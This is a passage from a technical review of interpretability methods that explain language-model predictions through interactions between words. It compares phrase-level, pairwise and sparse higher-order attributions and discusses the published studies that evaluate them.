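(β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) = β₁β₂ + β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂ + γ₁γ₂.

Only β₁β₂ counts towards the phrase. (The full method has further rules for the network's constants.) The network also uses curved functions such as tanh, for which the output of a sum is not the sum of the outputs. There the phrase's share is

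½ · [tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½ · [tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)],

which is the average of what β adds when it comes first and what it adds when γ is already there. This is the Shapley value for two players. After the last word, the classifier's final weights turn β into the phrase's score.

Murdoch and colleagues measured the effect of negation in phrases such as "isn't a bad film" by subtracting the scores of the negation word and the phrase it negates from the score of the whole phrase. The results differed clearly between negated criticism and negated praise, which suggests their LSTM had learned how negation works. In "used to be my favorite", their method gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Earlier methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative because their scores for the word already included the effect of the surrounding words.

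Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) objected in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that contextual decomposition has a similar problem, since its formula for the phrase's share includes γ. With β = 1, the share is 0.76 when γ = 0 but 0.48 when γ = 1, although the phrase is the same. This also affects the interactions, which are differences between a phrase's score and the scores of its parts. They are wrong if the parts' scores already include effects of one part on the other.

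Their alternative, sampling and occlusion, needs only the model's outputs. It replaces the words around the phrase with others that a small language model considers likely, and then masks the phrase:

score = average over sampled surroundings of [output with the phrase − output with the phrase masked].

In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples of the ten words next to each phrase. The resulting score reflects the phrase's effect across many possible sentences, so it is less specific to the sentence the user wants explained.

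### Building the tree

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended contextual decomposition to other kinds of networks and used it to build trees from the bottom up. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition, starts with single words and repeatedly extends the most promising groups by one adjacent word. It ranks possible extensions by how much they raise the group's score. As with group ablation, this increase includes the new word's individual effect.

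The tree can help locate an error. In one review that an LSTM wrongly rated as positive, the method correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about a film that could not rise above the ordinary, as negative. The mistake appeared only where the tree joined the two phrases. Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students to use explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. For film reviews, the students beat chance only with the trees and with plain contextual decomposition. Those two did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that the tree adds anything to the phrase scores.

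HEDGE, introduced in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020), works from the top down. It starts with the whole text, cuts it where the interaction between the left and right parts is weakest, and repeats this until only single words remain. It measures the interaction with the Shapley interaction index, using whole spans in place of words and averaging over the neighbouring spans only. To score a span, HEDGE masks every word outside it, then takes the classifier's output for the predicted class minus its output for the closest rival class.

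For "a waste of good performance", HEDGE gave its highest score to "waste of good", which shows "waste" overriding a word of praise. When Chen and colleagues built the tree from the bottom up instead, it did not join "waste" and "good" until the top level. They attribute this to the many small units at the bottom, whose interaction scores are less accurate, and to early errors carrying over into later merges. HEDGE also found the double negative "never fails" in a review that BERT rated correctly, while an LSTM missed the interaction and got the review wrong.

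For six words, a tree that divides each span in two contains only five of the 15 possible spans of two or more words. No two of these can partly overlap, so a tree that contains "waste of good" cannot also contain "good performance".

### Agreement with people, and with the model

Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores with human judgements on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences in which people rated the sentiment of every grammatical phrase. The table shows the correlations for two classifiers. GradSHAP, included for comparison, scores single words and adds those scores to get the score for a phrase.

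| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Masking the phrase in its original context | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Sampling and occlusion did best on both models, but only slightly better than a sum of single-word scores. Both versions of contextual decomposition did worse than that sum. The comparison measures how plausible the explanations seem to people, not how accurately they reflect what the model computes.

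Readers can often guess a model's prediction from a phrase explanation. Chen and colleagues showed nine annotators the highest-scoring word or phrase from each of 100 film reviews and asked them to guess what an LSTM had predicted. The annotators were right 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME's single words and 68% with agglomerative contextual decomposition. For BERT, a more accurate classifier, they were right only 75% of the time with HEDGE.

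They also tested the models' behaviour directly by removing the words of the top-scoring span and putting them back at random places in the sentence. On the Treebank sentences, this lowered BERT's probability for its original prediction by 0.124 on average, but the LSTM's by only 0.020. BERT's prediction evidently depended on the words being together, or at least in order. Scattering them also makes the sentence ungrammatical, so breaking up a meaningful phrase may not account for the whole drop.

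### When the deciding words are apart

The span methods assume that words interact mostly with their neighbours. Chen and colleagues make this assumption to save computation. Jin and colleagues found some support for it, since agreement with human ratings stopped improving once they resampled a large enough region around each phrase. But people had rated unbroken phrases, so agreement with their ratings doesn't measure how well a method finds links between separated words.

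Spans can handle some long-distance effects well. Murdoch and colleagues discuss a review that praises an actress for its first 12 words and then says "but it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". Contextual decomposition gave the opening a positive score even though the LSTM rated the whole review negative. A tree can show this as one positive span, one negative span and the result of joining them. A pair table would have to spread the interaction between the two clauses over 120 word pairs.

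The difficulty comes when only a few words in each clause matter. For example, two classifiers might score the sentence "I did not at first enjoy it, but now I do" using only the words "not", "enjoy" and "but". In both, "enjoy" alone gives a score of 2, and adding "not" lowers it to −2. In the first, "but" has an effect only when both other words are present, where it raises the score by 3. In the second, "but" raises the score by 3 whenever "not" is present, with or without "enjoy".

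| Deciding words kept | First classifier | Second classifier | A span that keeps exactly these |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | "did" |
| not | 0 | 0 | "not" |
| enjoy | 2 | 2 | "enjoy" |
| but | 0 | 0 | "but" |
| not, enjoy | −2 | −2 | "not at first enjoy" |
| enjoy, but | 2 | 2 | "enjoy it but" |
| not, but | 0 | 3 | – |
| all three | 1 | 1 | "not at first enjoy it but" |

The classifiers differ only when "not" and "but" are present and "enjoy" is masked. Every span that contains both "not" and "but" also contains "enjoy", so scoring each span by masking everything outside it never tests this case. Each of the 66 spans in the sentence therefore gets the same score for both classifiers, even though the first has a three-word effect and the second has only pair effects.

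A span tree for either classifier could show −2 for "not at first enjoy it" and +1 for the six-word span that also includes "but". A reader would correctly conclude that the complaint does not stand. But the +1 is the total of all the effects inside that span, and the tree does not show which three words produce it or whether they act as a triple.

The pair table, by contrast, gives either the wrong total or interactions that the classifier doesn't have. For the first classifier, the only nonzero Möbius coefficient for a pair is −4, for "not" and "enjoy". Adding the 2 for "enjoy" gives −2, but the classifier rates the sentence as positive. Shapley-Taylor pair scores add up to the correct total of 1 because they divide the missing 3 equally among the three pairs. As a result, the table shows "but" interacting with "not" and with "enjoy" separately, which it does not do in this classifier.

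Adding the triple solves both problems. The three coefficients (2 for "enjoy", −4 for the pair "not" and "enjoy", and 3 for the triple) reproduce the first classifier's output on all 2,048 masked versions of the sentence.

One response is to keep the tree but allow gaps in its groups of words. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) lets any two sets of words merge, even if they are not adjacent. It needs about n² attribution scores for an n-word text, or 400 for 20 words, and each score can require many model runs. *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build trees, criticises this approach as slow. Archipelago's merged sets can also have gaps. The final groups in both Archipelago and the 2022 method cannot partly overlap, so an explanation cannot show "not" with "enjoy" and "not" with "but" as separate effects.

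### How interactions change with distance

The more often separated words interact in real models, the more the ban on gaps matters. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) studied these interactions with Shapley-Taylor pair scores in two older models, GPT-2 and BERT. GPT-2 predicts the next token, and BERT predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides. The passages came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and were cut to 20 tokens each.

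Both models give a probability for every token in their vocabulary, so each pair of words has a separate interaction value for every token. Singhvi and colleagues treated these values as a vector and divided its length by the length of the vector for the unmasked text. The result is never negative, so it shows how strongly two words interact but not whether they reinforce or cancel each other.

In both models, the average score fell steadily as the two words moved from one to six tokens apart. It also fell as the pair moved away from the predicted token. The researchers conclude that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, a collection of words whose effects simply add up.

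This only partly supports the neighbour assumption. Judging by the range of the plots, the averages fell by roughly a quarter, so much of the score remained at six tokens. Some of that remainder may be noise, because the researchers estimated the scores from random samples, and a noisy vector has a length above zero even when there is no true interaction. But while most words five tokens apart have little to do with each other, a few, like "not" and "but" in the example above, may interact strongly, and an average can hide them.

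Singhvi and colleagues then asked whether grammar matters once distance is held fixed. They counted the dependency links between two words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" is next to both "acting" and "fails", but it is one link from "fails" and two from "acting". If the models use grammar, "never" and "fails" should interact more than "never" and "acting". In GPT-2, all the statistically significant correlations between the number of links and the pair score were negative, as they should be if the model uses grammar. In BERT, some were negative and some positive.

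The effect is small. The GPT-2 correlations lie between −0.05 and −0.09, although the researchers call the relationship strong in their summary. A correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks of the scores. The finding also differs from the one in the earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), where the link with grammar was clear in BERT rather than GPT-2. That version used texts of up to 50 tokens instead of 20, which may be one reason for the reversal. Until someone repeats the measurement, it is safer not to assume that the link is stronger in either model.

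The idiom results are more consistent. In the 2025 version, two words from the same fixed expression interacted more than the average pair at the same distances, in both GPT-2 and BERT. Expressions whose words change meaning, such as "close call", had higher interaction scores than those whose words keep their usual meaning, such as "near miss". Words in both kinds of expression often occur together, so frequency alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The 2024 version found the same general pattern in BERT, but in GPT-2 only at larger distances.

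Idioms fit the phrase view well, since they are usually short and mostly unbroken. But a study of pairs can't show whether a high score for "break" and "leg" in "break a leg" comes from those two words or from all three, because Shapley-Taylor pair scores absorb larger effects. Singhvi and colleagues list the restriction to pairs and the small size of their models as limitations.

Studies of more recent models have found groups of words or sentences that act together in particular inputs despite being far apart. In question answering, researchers have identified such groups among sentences from different parts of a text. Another example is the group "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" in Qin and colleagues' egg-laying question, but one input is not enough to tell how common such groups are. A span explanation could include this group only by scoring everything from "NOT" to "dogs" as one unit.

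## The case that language models learn effects of three or more words

Examples of distant words acting together show only that effects of three or more words exist. Training gives a more general reason to expect models to learn them. A language model learns by predicting text, so if words in ordinary text depend on one another in ways that pairs can't capture, a model that learns those dependencies will predict better. Researchers can look for such dependencies in the text itself, without using a model.

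### Dependence among three words in ordinary text

Hernández, Zanette and Samengo (2018), in *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables*, did this for two books, Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind*. They cut each book into 512 parts (295 words each for Darwin, 175 for Russell) and recorded which of 400 moderately frequent words occurred in each part.

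Their method relies on entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. For any three words, they worked out the most unpredictable distribution that still matches how often each pair of words occurs together. This distribution contains all the dependence between pairs and nothing more. The triple dependence is how much more predictable the real text is:

triple dependence = H(pairs only) − H(actual), with H as the entropy.

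In an extreme case, every part of a book contains either exactly one of the three words or all three, and these four possibilities are equally common. Each word then occurs in half the parts, and knowing whether one is present doesn't help predict either of the others. Pair counts would therefore match what chance would produce, even though the presence or absence of any two words determines whether the third is present. The pairs-only distribution has an entropy of 3 bits and the actual one has 2, so the triple dependence is 1 bit.

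Among real words, most of the dependence comes from pairs. On average, 11% of the dependence within a group of three words was purely triple in one book and 13% in the other. Triple dependence was larger than pair dependence in 7% and 9% of the groups, and each of the 400 words belonged to at least one such group. The largest triple dependence in Darwin, 0.065 bits, was for "America", "south" and "north", which tend to occur two at a time but not all together. Pairs still accounted for 84% of the total dependence in that group.

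Most of the dependences were tiny. Fewer than 0.4% of the groups had a total above 0.05 bits, and values below 0.01 bits could be due to chance, so noise may have affected the averages.

Hernández and colleagues think that triple dependence in text comes mainly from topics. A passage about South America uses "south" and "America" because of its subject, and they expect that much of the triple dependence would disappear if one added the subject as a variable. But a language model receives only the words and has to infer the subject from them. Learning the dependence can therefore help the model, whatever its cause.

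There is a bigger problem with using these results to argue for interactions of order three. When a model predicts one of the three words, only the other two are inputs. Let x₁ and x₂ be +1 if the input words are present and −1 if they are absent. The log-odds that the third word is present are then

c + J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + K·x₁x₂,

and K is zero exactly when there is no triple dependence. For example, "cell" might suggest "phone" or "prisoner" and "wax" might suggest "candle", but together they suggest "bee". The three words are dependent as a triple, while the explanation of the prediction "bee" needs only an interaction between "cell" and "wax". The study is therefore evidence against single-word attribution, and a pairwise explanation can accommodate it. Evidence for interactions among three input words would have to come from groups of at least four words, which Hernández and colleagues did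 not measure.

### Does attention limit a model to pairs?

One objection is that, given how language models are designed, pairs of words seem to be enough to explain their output. Current language models are transformers, in which tokens exchange information through a step called attention. For each token, attention calculates a score with every token it can draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of those tokens' contents. Each score involves only two tokens. *Nexus* (2025), which proposes a different form of attention, states that the weights model only direct interactions between pairs of tokens.

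It doesn't follow even for a single attention step. Because the weights add up to 1, adding a word reduces the weights of all the others. Suppose that a token gives equal weight to itself and to whichever of three other words remain after masking, where masking here means deleting a word. Its own content is 0 and each word's content is 12. The output is then 0 with no words, 12/2 = 6 with one, 24/3 = 8 with two and 36/4 = 9 with all three. The Möbius coefficient is

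The interaction is 8 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −4 for each pair and 9 − 3·8 + 3·6 − 0 = 3 for the triple.

So a step that compares tokens only in pairs has produced a three-word effect. The effect is uninteresting because it reflects only dilution, but a surrogate limited to pairs cannot reproduce it.

Larger, more meaningful effects can build up over several layers. A transformer repeats attention many times, with other calculations in between. By the second layer, each token's representation already reflects other tokens, so comparing two tokens can involve many words of the input. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-attention*, give the example of a prompt that places Sam in Toronto and Toronto in Canada, adds similar facts about Peter and Paris, and asks which country Sam lives in. One layer could connect Sam with Toronto, and a later layer could connect Toronto with Canada. A model that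 finds the answer this way combines the name in the question with both facts.

Theoretical results that seem to support the objection are mostly about efficiency. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a proof that a network that combines two steps like these within one layer needs almost as many parallel copies of attention as there are items to look up. The survey *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) summarises a similar result, that self-attention is parameter-efficient at representing pairwise tasks but not tasks that involve three tokens at a time. One such task is to find a matching triple anywhere in the input, which is harder than responding to three particular words.

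*Nexus* accepts that ordinary attention can compute the combined effect of three tokens through a sequence of pairwise steps, but criticises this as inefficient. Comparing three tokens at once also takes a lot of computation. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, the time needed to do this exactly grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, compared with the square for ordinary attention. For 1,000 tokens, that is about a billion comparisons instead of a million.

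### How layers determine the order

The number of layers in an ordinary transformer does not set an exact limit on the order of interactions. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) designed a simplified version in which it does. They used factored attention, in which the weights depend only on the tokens' positions. This removes the dilution effect, because deleting a word's content leaves the other weights unchanged. Like BERT, these networks predict a hidden token from the tokens on both sides.

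With one layer, the raw score for a candidate token is a weighted sum over the context, the tokens that the network can see. If each context token is a single number x_j, the score is

y = Σ a_j·x_j, summed over the context tokens j.

Each context token contributes separately to the prediction. Rende and colleagues call this a two-body interaction because they count both the context token and the predicted token.

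With two layers, the network squares the output of the first layer and adds the original input before applying the second:

y = Σ a_j · [ x_j + (Σ b_jk·x_k)² ], where the outer sum runs over j and the inner sum over k.

With two context tokens, the squared part is

(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)² = b₁²x₁² + 2b₁b₂x₁x₂ + b₂²x₂².

The middle term multiplies the two tokens, so the score now contains interactions between pairs of context tokens. Each interaction also involves the predicted token, which makes it a three-body interaction.

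Each additional layer adds a squaring, which doubles the largest number of context tokens the network can multiply together. A network with n layers can therefore have interactions among up to 2^(n−1) context tokens, or 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens in total. If masking replaces a token's number with a fixed placeholder value, the raw score has no Möbius coefficients for groups of more than 2^(n−1) words.

| Layers | Largest interaction, counting the predicted token | Largest interaction among context tokens |
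|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 33 | 32 |

A single-word surrogate can therefore reproduce the raw scores of the one-layer network exactly, and a pairwise surrogate can do the same for the two-layer network. A pairwise surrogate generally can't reproduce the scores exactly when the network has three or more layers.

### Learning small interactions before large ones

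Rende and colleagues first trained these networks on artificial sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of ten, in which the tokens interacted in groups of four. The best possible prediction of a token therefore depended on interactions among three context tokens. A one-layer network predicted only as well as the best two-body fit, and a two-layer network only as well as the best three-body fit. Only the three-layer network reached the lowest possible error.

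The three-layer network's error fell in stages, levelling off at the error of the two-body fit, then at that of the three-body fit, and finally reaching the four-body optimum. The network learned the effects of single context tokens first, then pairs, then triples.

The two-layer formula suggests why. The slope of a square is zero at zero, so when the weights b are close to zero, a small change in them barely affects the output. A small change in the weights a has an immediate effect because they also multiply the original input. Training therefore adjusts the last layer first. The researchers tracked how far each layer's weights had moved and found that the last layer changed first, then the middle layer, then the first layer.

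Nobody knows the true interactions in natural language. Most of the experiments used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rende and colleagues trained factored networks with two, four and six layers on the stories, then used each network to generate a "clone", a version of the text meant to keep only the interactions that the network can represent. By their formula, the clones were limited to interactions up to orders 3, 9 and 33, respectively.

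Each clone was made by taking 620 passages of 128 tokens and repeatedly replacing individual tokens with ones that the network proposed. The resulting text can be ungrammatical. For example, one passage from the two-layer clone includes the words "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

They then trained a four-layer model similar to BERT on the original stories and tested it on the clones during training. For about the first 6,000 steps, its error fell at almost the same rate on all the clones. The error then changed little after 10,000 steps on the two-layer clone and levelled off after 30,000 on the four-layer clone. On the six-layer clone and a clone made with a standard BERT, it kept falling until training ended.

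A two-layer version of GPT-Neo, a model that predicts the next token, gave similar results. Its error on the low-order clones stopped falling within 500 steps, while its error on the higher-order ones fell throughout training. The BERT-like model also showed this pattern on Wikipedia articles.

### What the clones show about pairs

Rende and colleagues conclude that transformers learn interactions of increasing order. The two-layer clone is the most relevant to whether pairs suffice, because the network that produced it has interactions between at most two context tokens. Both models kept improving on text with larger interactions after they stopped improving on this clone, which suggests that they were learning something pairs of context tokens can't express.

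The experiment doesn't show whether triples were responsible. By the researchers' count, the smallest clone includes three-body interactions and the next one allows up to nine-body interactions. Counting only context words, this is a jump from pairs to groups of up to eight. Only the artificial data separated pairs from triples, and those data were designed to contain triples.

The limits on the clones are also less exact than the formula implies. The researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales a token's internal numbers according to their overall spread, to stabilise training on the stories. The scale depends on many words at once, so even the two-layer network can have effects larger than pairs. The study's appendix also gives a different formula for the maximum order, n + 1, which would make the limits 3, 5 and 7 and agrees with the first formula only for the smallest clone.

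The clones differ in more than the size of their interactions. Each layer adds about 8 million parameters, so the six-layer network has three times as many as the two-layer one. It can also fit the stories better for reasons that may be unrelated to interaction size. A model that gradually gets better at fluent English might keep improving on whichever clone is closest to fluent English. The factored networks predicted the original stories better when they had more layers. This is consistent with text containing large interactions, but the extra parameters could also explain some of the improvement.

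A smaller concern is that the clones may keep traces of larger interactions that the network could not have produced, since each passage starts as real text. Rende and colleagues found that the test error changed little when they used 70 rounds of replacement instead of 20, though they can't rule out remaining traces. Any such traces probably made the low-order clones more similar to the original stories, which would have hidden some of the difference between the clones.

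All these measurements are averages over many passages, so they show what a model has learned from a body of text but not which words determined a particular prediction. A model could learn thousands of large interactions and use none of them for most sentences, and a pairwise explanation of those sentences would then lose nothing. But a model that rarely uses three-word interactions may depend on one for the sentence a user wants explained.

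### An altered trolley problem

Kang and colleagues examined one such prediction with a variant of the trolley problem. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and the reader must decide whether to pull a lever to divert it. In the variant, the trolley is heading away from them, and the last sentence adds that pulling the lever may cause the reader physical strain, "as you haven't yet stretched". The model then has to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The right answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

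The value function was the log-probability of "True" minus the log-probability of "False", so a negative score meant that a word or group pushed the model towards the wrong answer. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two uses of "trolley", and its scores for the last sentence suggested that it helped. SPEX, which searches for a small number of influential groups (of up to about five words in this study), found a negative four-word interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley". Kang and colleagues point out that these words are typical of the original puzzle and suggest that the model may have overfitted to it. The four words come from three different sentences, so no short phrase contains them all.

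Butler and colleagues later reported a test of this explanation using synonyms. Replacing "trolley" alone with words such as "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on the model's answers, even though SHAP had ranked it as the most harmful word. Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is useful independent evidence because a prompt with synonyms is still normal English, unlike a prompt full of placeholders.

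But the test doesn't show that the effect depends on all four words. If the effect did, replacing both uses of "trolley" should have removed it, unless the model treats a tram as equivalent to a trolley. "Pulling" and "lever" may have been enough to cause the error, which would make it a pair effect. The words could also be substitutes for one another, so that the model recognises the familiar puzzle as long as some of them remain. Substitutable words can also produce a nonzero four-word coefficient. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would help distinguish these possibilities.

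Kang and colleagues gave the same prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, which answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. This time, SPEX found a strong three-word interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet" in the last sentence, a negative interaction between the opening "A" and "trolley", and negative scores for many single words in the last sentence. The words in the triple are adjacent, so a method that scores phrases could have scored them as a unit.

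The researchers then deleted the whole last sentence, and accuracy rose to 20.8%. Based on the prompt's meaning alone, this is surprising, because the risk of strain is another reason not to pull the lever. If the second figure is also based on 1,000 runs, a difference of nine percentage points is very unlikely to be chance. The result therefore supports the finding that the sentence made the model's answers worse, but the sentence was not the main cause of the error, since the model still answered wrongly almost four times out of five without it.

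Deleting the sentence does not confirm the triple, because it removes the individual effects of all 15 words and every pair and larger group that includes any of them. The negative single-word scores might account for the entire improvement. To test the triple, one would keep the rest of the prompt and compare the eight versions in which "you", "haven't" and "yet" are each kept or masked. If the interaction between "haven't" and "yet" were the same with and without "you", these words would have no three-word effect in that prompt, even if the sentence as a whole misled the model.

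## The case for a short list of word groups of any size

An explanation can include one group of three words without including every group of three. Three coefficients were enough to match the first invented classifier's output on every masked version of "I did not at first enjoy it, but now I do", which a full table of the sentence's 55 word pairs cannot do.

Some researchers therefore propose keeping only the few word groups with the largest effects, whatever their size, rather than choosing between pairs and all orders. This works only if the value function is sparse, meaning that only a few of the possible interactions are large. Quanshi Zhang's team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has pursued the idea with Möbius coefficients. Kang, Butler and their colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, use Fourier coefficients.

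### AND and OR interactions

Möbius coefficients describe AND interactions, but some effects need only one word from a group. For example, either of two insults may be enough to make a review negative, with the second adding nothing. An OR interaction represents this with one term, which applies when at least one of the group's words is present. Without OR terms, the same rule needs an AND term for every subset of its words.

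*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), a study of legal judgments from Zhang's group, describes how to find both kinds. The method first splits the value function into two parts,

v(T) = v_and(T) + v_or(T), for every set T of kept words.

It then calculates the two kinds of coefficient separately:

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v_and(T)

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v_or(all words outside T)

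Both sums run over every T inside S. Every possible split reproduces the model's outputs exactly, so the method must choose one. It sets v_and = ½v + γ and v_or = ½v − γ, with a separate adjustable number γ for each masked version, and searches for the values of γ that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. LASSO regression uses the same kind of penalty because it tends to set weak coefficients to zero. The method then discards all coefficients below a small threshold.

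The invented "never fails" example shows what the penalty does. Each row of this table reproduces the four outputs (0, −1, −2 and 2) exactly.

| Explanation | "never" | "fails" | Both words (AND) | Either word (OR) | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND terms only | −1 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| First split | 0 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 6 |
| Second split | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 6 |

The penalty is lower for either split than for the AND terms alone, but it is the same for both splits. Depending on the row, "never" lowers the score, leaves it unchanged or raises it, and the pair's AND effect is 5, 4 or 3, although the model's outputs are the same in every row.

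This is a serious objection to reading the terms as the model's own rules because the method, as its users acknowledge, picks the split that looks sparsest. Qin and colleagues defend the procedure by pointing out that an OR interaction is mathematically a special kind of AND interaction, and that including both gives sparser explanations. But a sparser explanation is not necessarily closer to how the model computes its answer.

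### Leaving terms out

An explanation that keeps every interaction always matches the model exactly, so a test of sparsity has to check whether the explanation still matches after most interactions are removed. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, using OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They scored its next-word predictions, such as "beginner" after a sentence about being "a green hand in painting". They kept only the 50, 100, 150 or 200 largest interactions and compared the outputs calculated from these with the model's actual outputs on all the masked versions of each sentence. The match was close and usually improved as they added interactions. However, they measured how much the errors varied among versions with similar outputs, which would miss an error that shifted all of those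 outputs by the same amount.

Qin and colleagues report very small errors for more recent models when they keep only the largest 3% or 5% of interactions, but that can still be a long list. A 13-word question, like the one about animals that lay eggs, has 2^13 AND terms and as many OR terms, or 16,384 in total. Three percent of that is about 490 terms, while a pairwise explanation of the same question has 92, including the constant.

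### When theory predicts sparsity

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove that interactions must be sparse under certain conditions. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(none) over all sets S that keep m of the n words. The conditions are:

1. No interaction involves more than M words, where M is smaller than n.
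2. The average ū(m) never falls as m increases, so the model becomes more confident, on average, as it sees more words.
3. Masking does not reduce confidence too steeply: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p.

The proof relies on writing ū(m) as the sum of the total effects of each order k, each multiplied by C(m,k)/C(n,k), the probability that a random set of m words contains a given group of k words. The third condition also keeps ū(n), the score for the full sentence, below n^p times the average score for a single word. Ren and colleagues use these facts to derive a limit on the total for each order. If every interaction that counts has at least a certain size, the limit on the total also limits the number of interactions.

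The exception is when positive and negative interactions cancel. Effects of +10 and −10 add up to zero, so the total is a poor guide to how many such effects there are. The formula for the limit therefore divides by the share of the effects that does not cancel, and the limit becomes very loose when that share is close to zero.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. For each sentence, they used AND interactions among ten words, which have 1,024 subsets. They counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5% as large as the sentence's largest one.

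| Model | Sentences that meet condition 2 | Salient interactions (average) | Theoretical limit (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

The models had far fewer salient interactions than the theory allows. Sentences that broke the second condition also had fairly few, between 43 and 80 on average, although the theorem does not cover them. But the count varied a lot between sentences. For OPT-1.3B the standard deviation was 52, larger than the average of 29, so some sentences must have had many more interactions than average.

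For ten words, a pair table has 55 scores and these lists average 29 to 51 salient interactions, so the lists save little space. They can, however, include groups of three or more words, which a pair table leaves out.

The same study found that very high-order interactions in OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B were usually close to zero. Ren and colleagues use this finding to justify their first condition, which the theorem assumes rather than proves. They argue that an effect requiring 100 particular words would usually indicate overfitting. In their test of the limit, however, they set M to 9 for ten-word inputs, which excludes only the group containing all ten words. Small effects can also add up. Ten words have 210 groups of six, so the combined effect of these groups may not be negligible even if a plot shows that each one's effect is close to zero.

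Ren and colleagues also list cases where they do not expect sparsity. One is a task that depends on every part of the input, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Another is a large OR rule, which they suggest removing from the output and treating as a single concept.

A third case is noise, which Möbius coefficients amplify. This is the main objection from Kang and colleagues, who avoid these coefficients for that reason. Noise here can include any small irregular changes in the output from one masked version to the next. If the errors in the outputs are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in a pair's Möbius coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.02. For a ten-word group, which needs 1,024 outputs, it is 0.32. The Fourier coefficient of the same ten words averages those outputs, so its error has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. Ren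 and colleagues acknowledge the amplification and cite a method for estimating small noise and removing it before calculating the interactions. This helps if the removed part is noise, but removing many small irregularities will also make almost any model look sparser.

### What models share and what changes with the prompt

If interactions reflect something the models have learned about language, different models should share some of them. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* tested this in June 2026 on pairs of open models, from BERT to Gemma 3, with ten words per prompt. It counted an interaction as shared if both models had it and it pushed their predictions in the same direction. For each prediction, the models shared 2 to 22 interactions on average, and 58 to 78 were not shared. The shared interactions tended to be stronger and to involve fewer words.

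By the study's measure, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score when both models were relatively advanced. The measure compares net totals, after positive and negative effects have cancelled. For example, if the only shared interaction is +3 and the others are +10 and −9, the shared part comes to 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, although it makes up only 3 of the 22 units of effect before cancelling.

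The study suggests that interactions that models do not share behave like noise, because they mostly cancel. If so, the useful list is very short and consists mainly of small groups, which would favor pairwise explanations. But these interactions cancel only on the full prompt, where all of them are active, and those that remain when some words are masked may not cancel. They could be real patterns specific to one model, or they could come from the noise amplification that Kang and colleagues describe, which would also produce many interactions of opposite sign that differ between models.

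Qin and colleagues examined how stable interactions are within a single model. They made trivial changes to the wording around multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and measured the interactions before and after in 50 open models. When the change altered a model's answer, about half of its salient interactions reversed sign. Only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

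Larger groups were the least stable. Models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example instructions and answers, were more stable than the base models they came from. Stability was also higher in larger models than in smaller ones, in models that use their whole network for every token than in those that use only part of it, and when the prompt included worked examples. In all four comparisons, the improvement came mainly from small groups. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make the small groups in an explanation more dependable but to have little effect on the large ones.

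This is a reason not to generalise from a four-word interaction found with one prompt, though the interaction could still have been present in the model's response to that prompt. Some of the instability may also come from the method, because it chooses a new split between AND and OR terms each time. In the "never fails" table, switching between two equally good splits changes the effect of "never" from 0 to 1.

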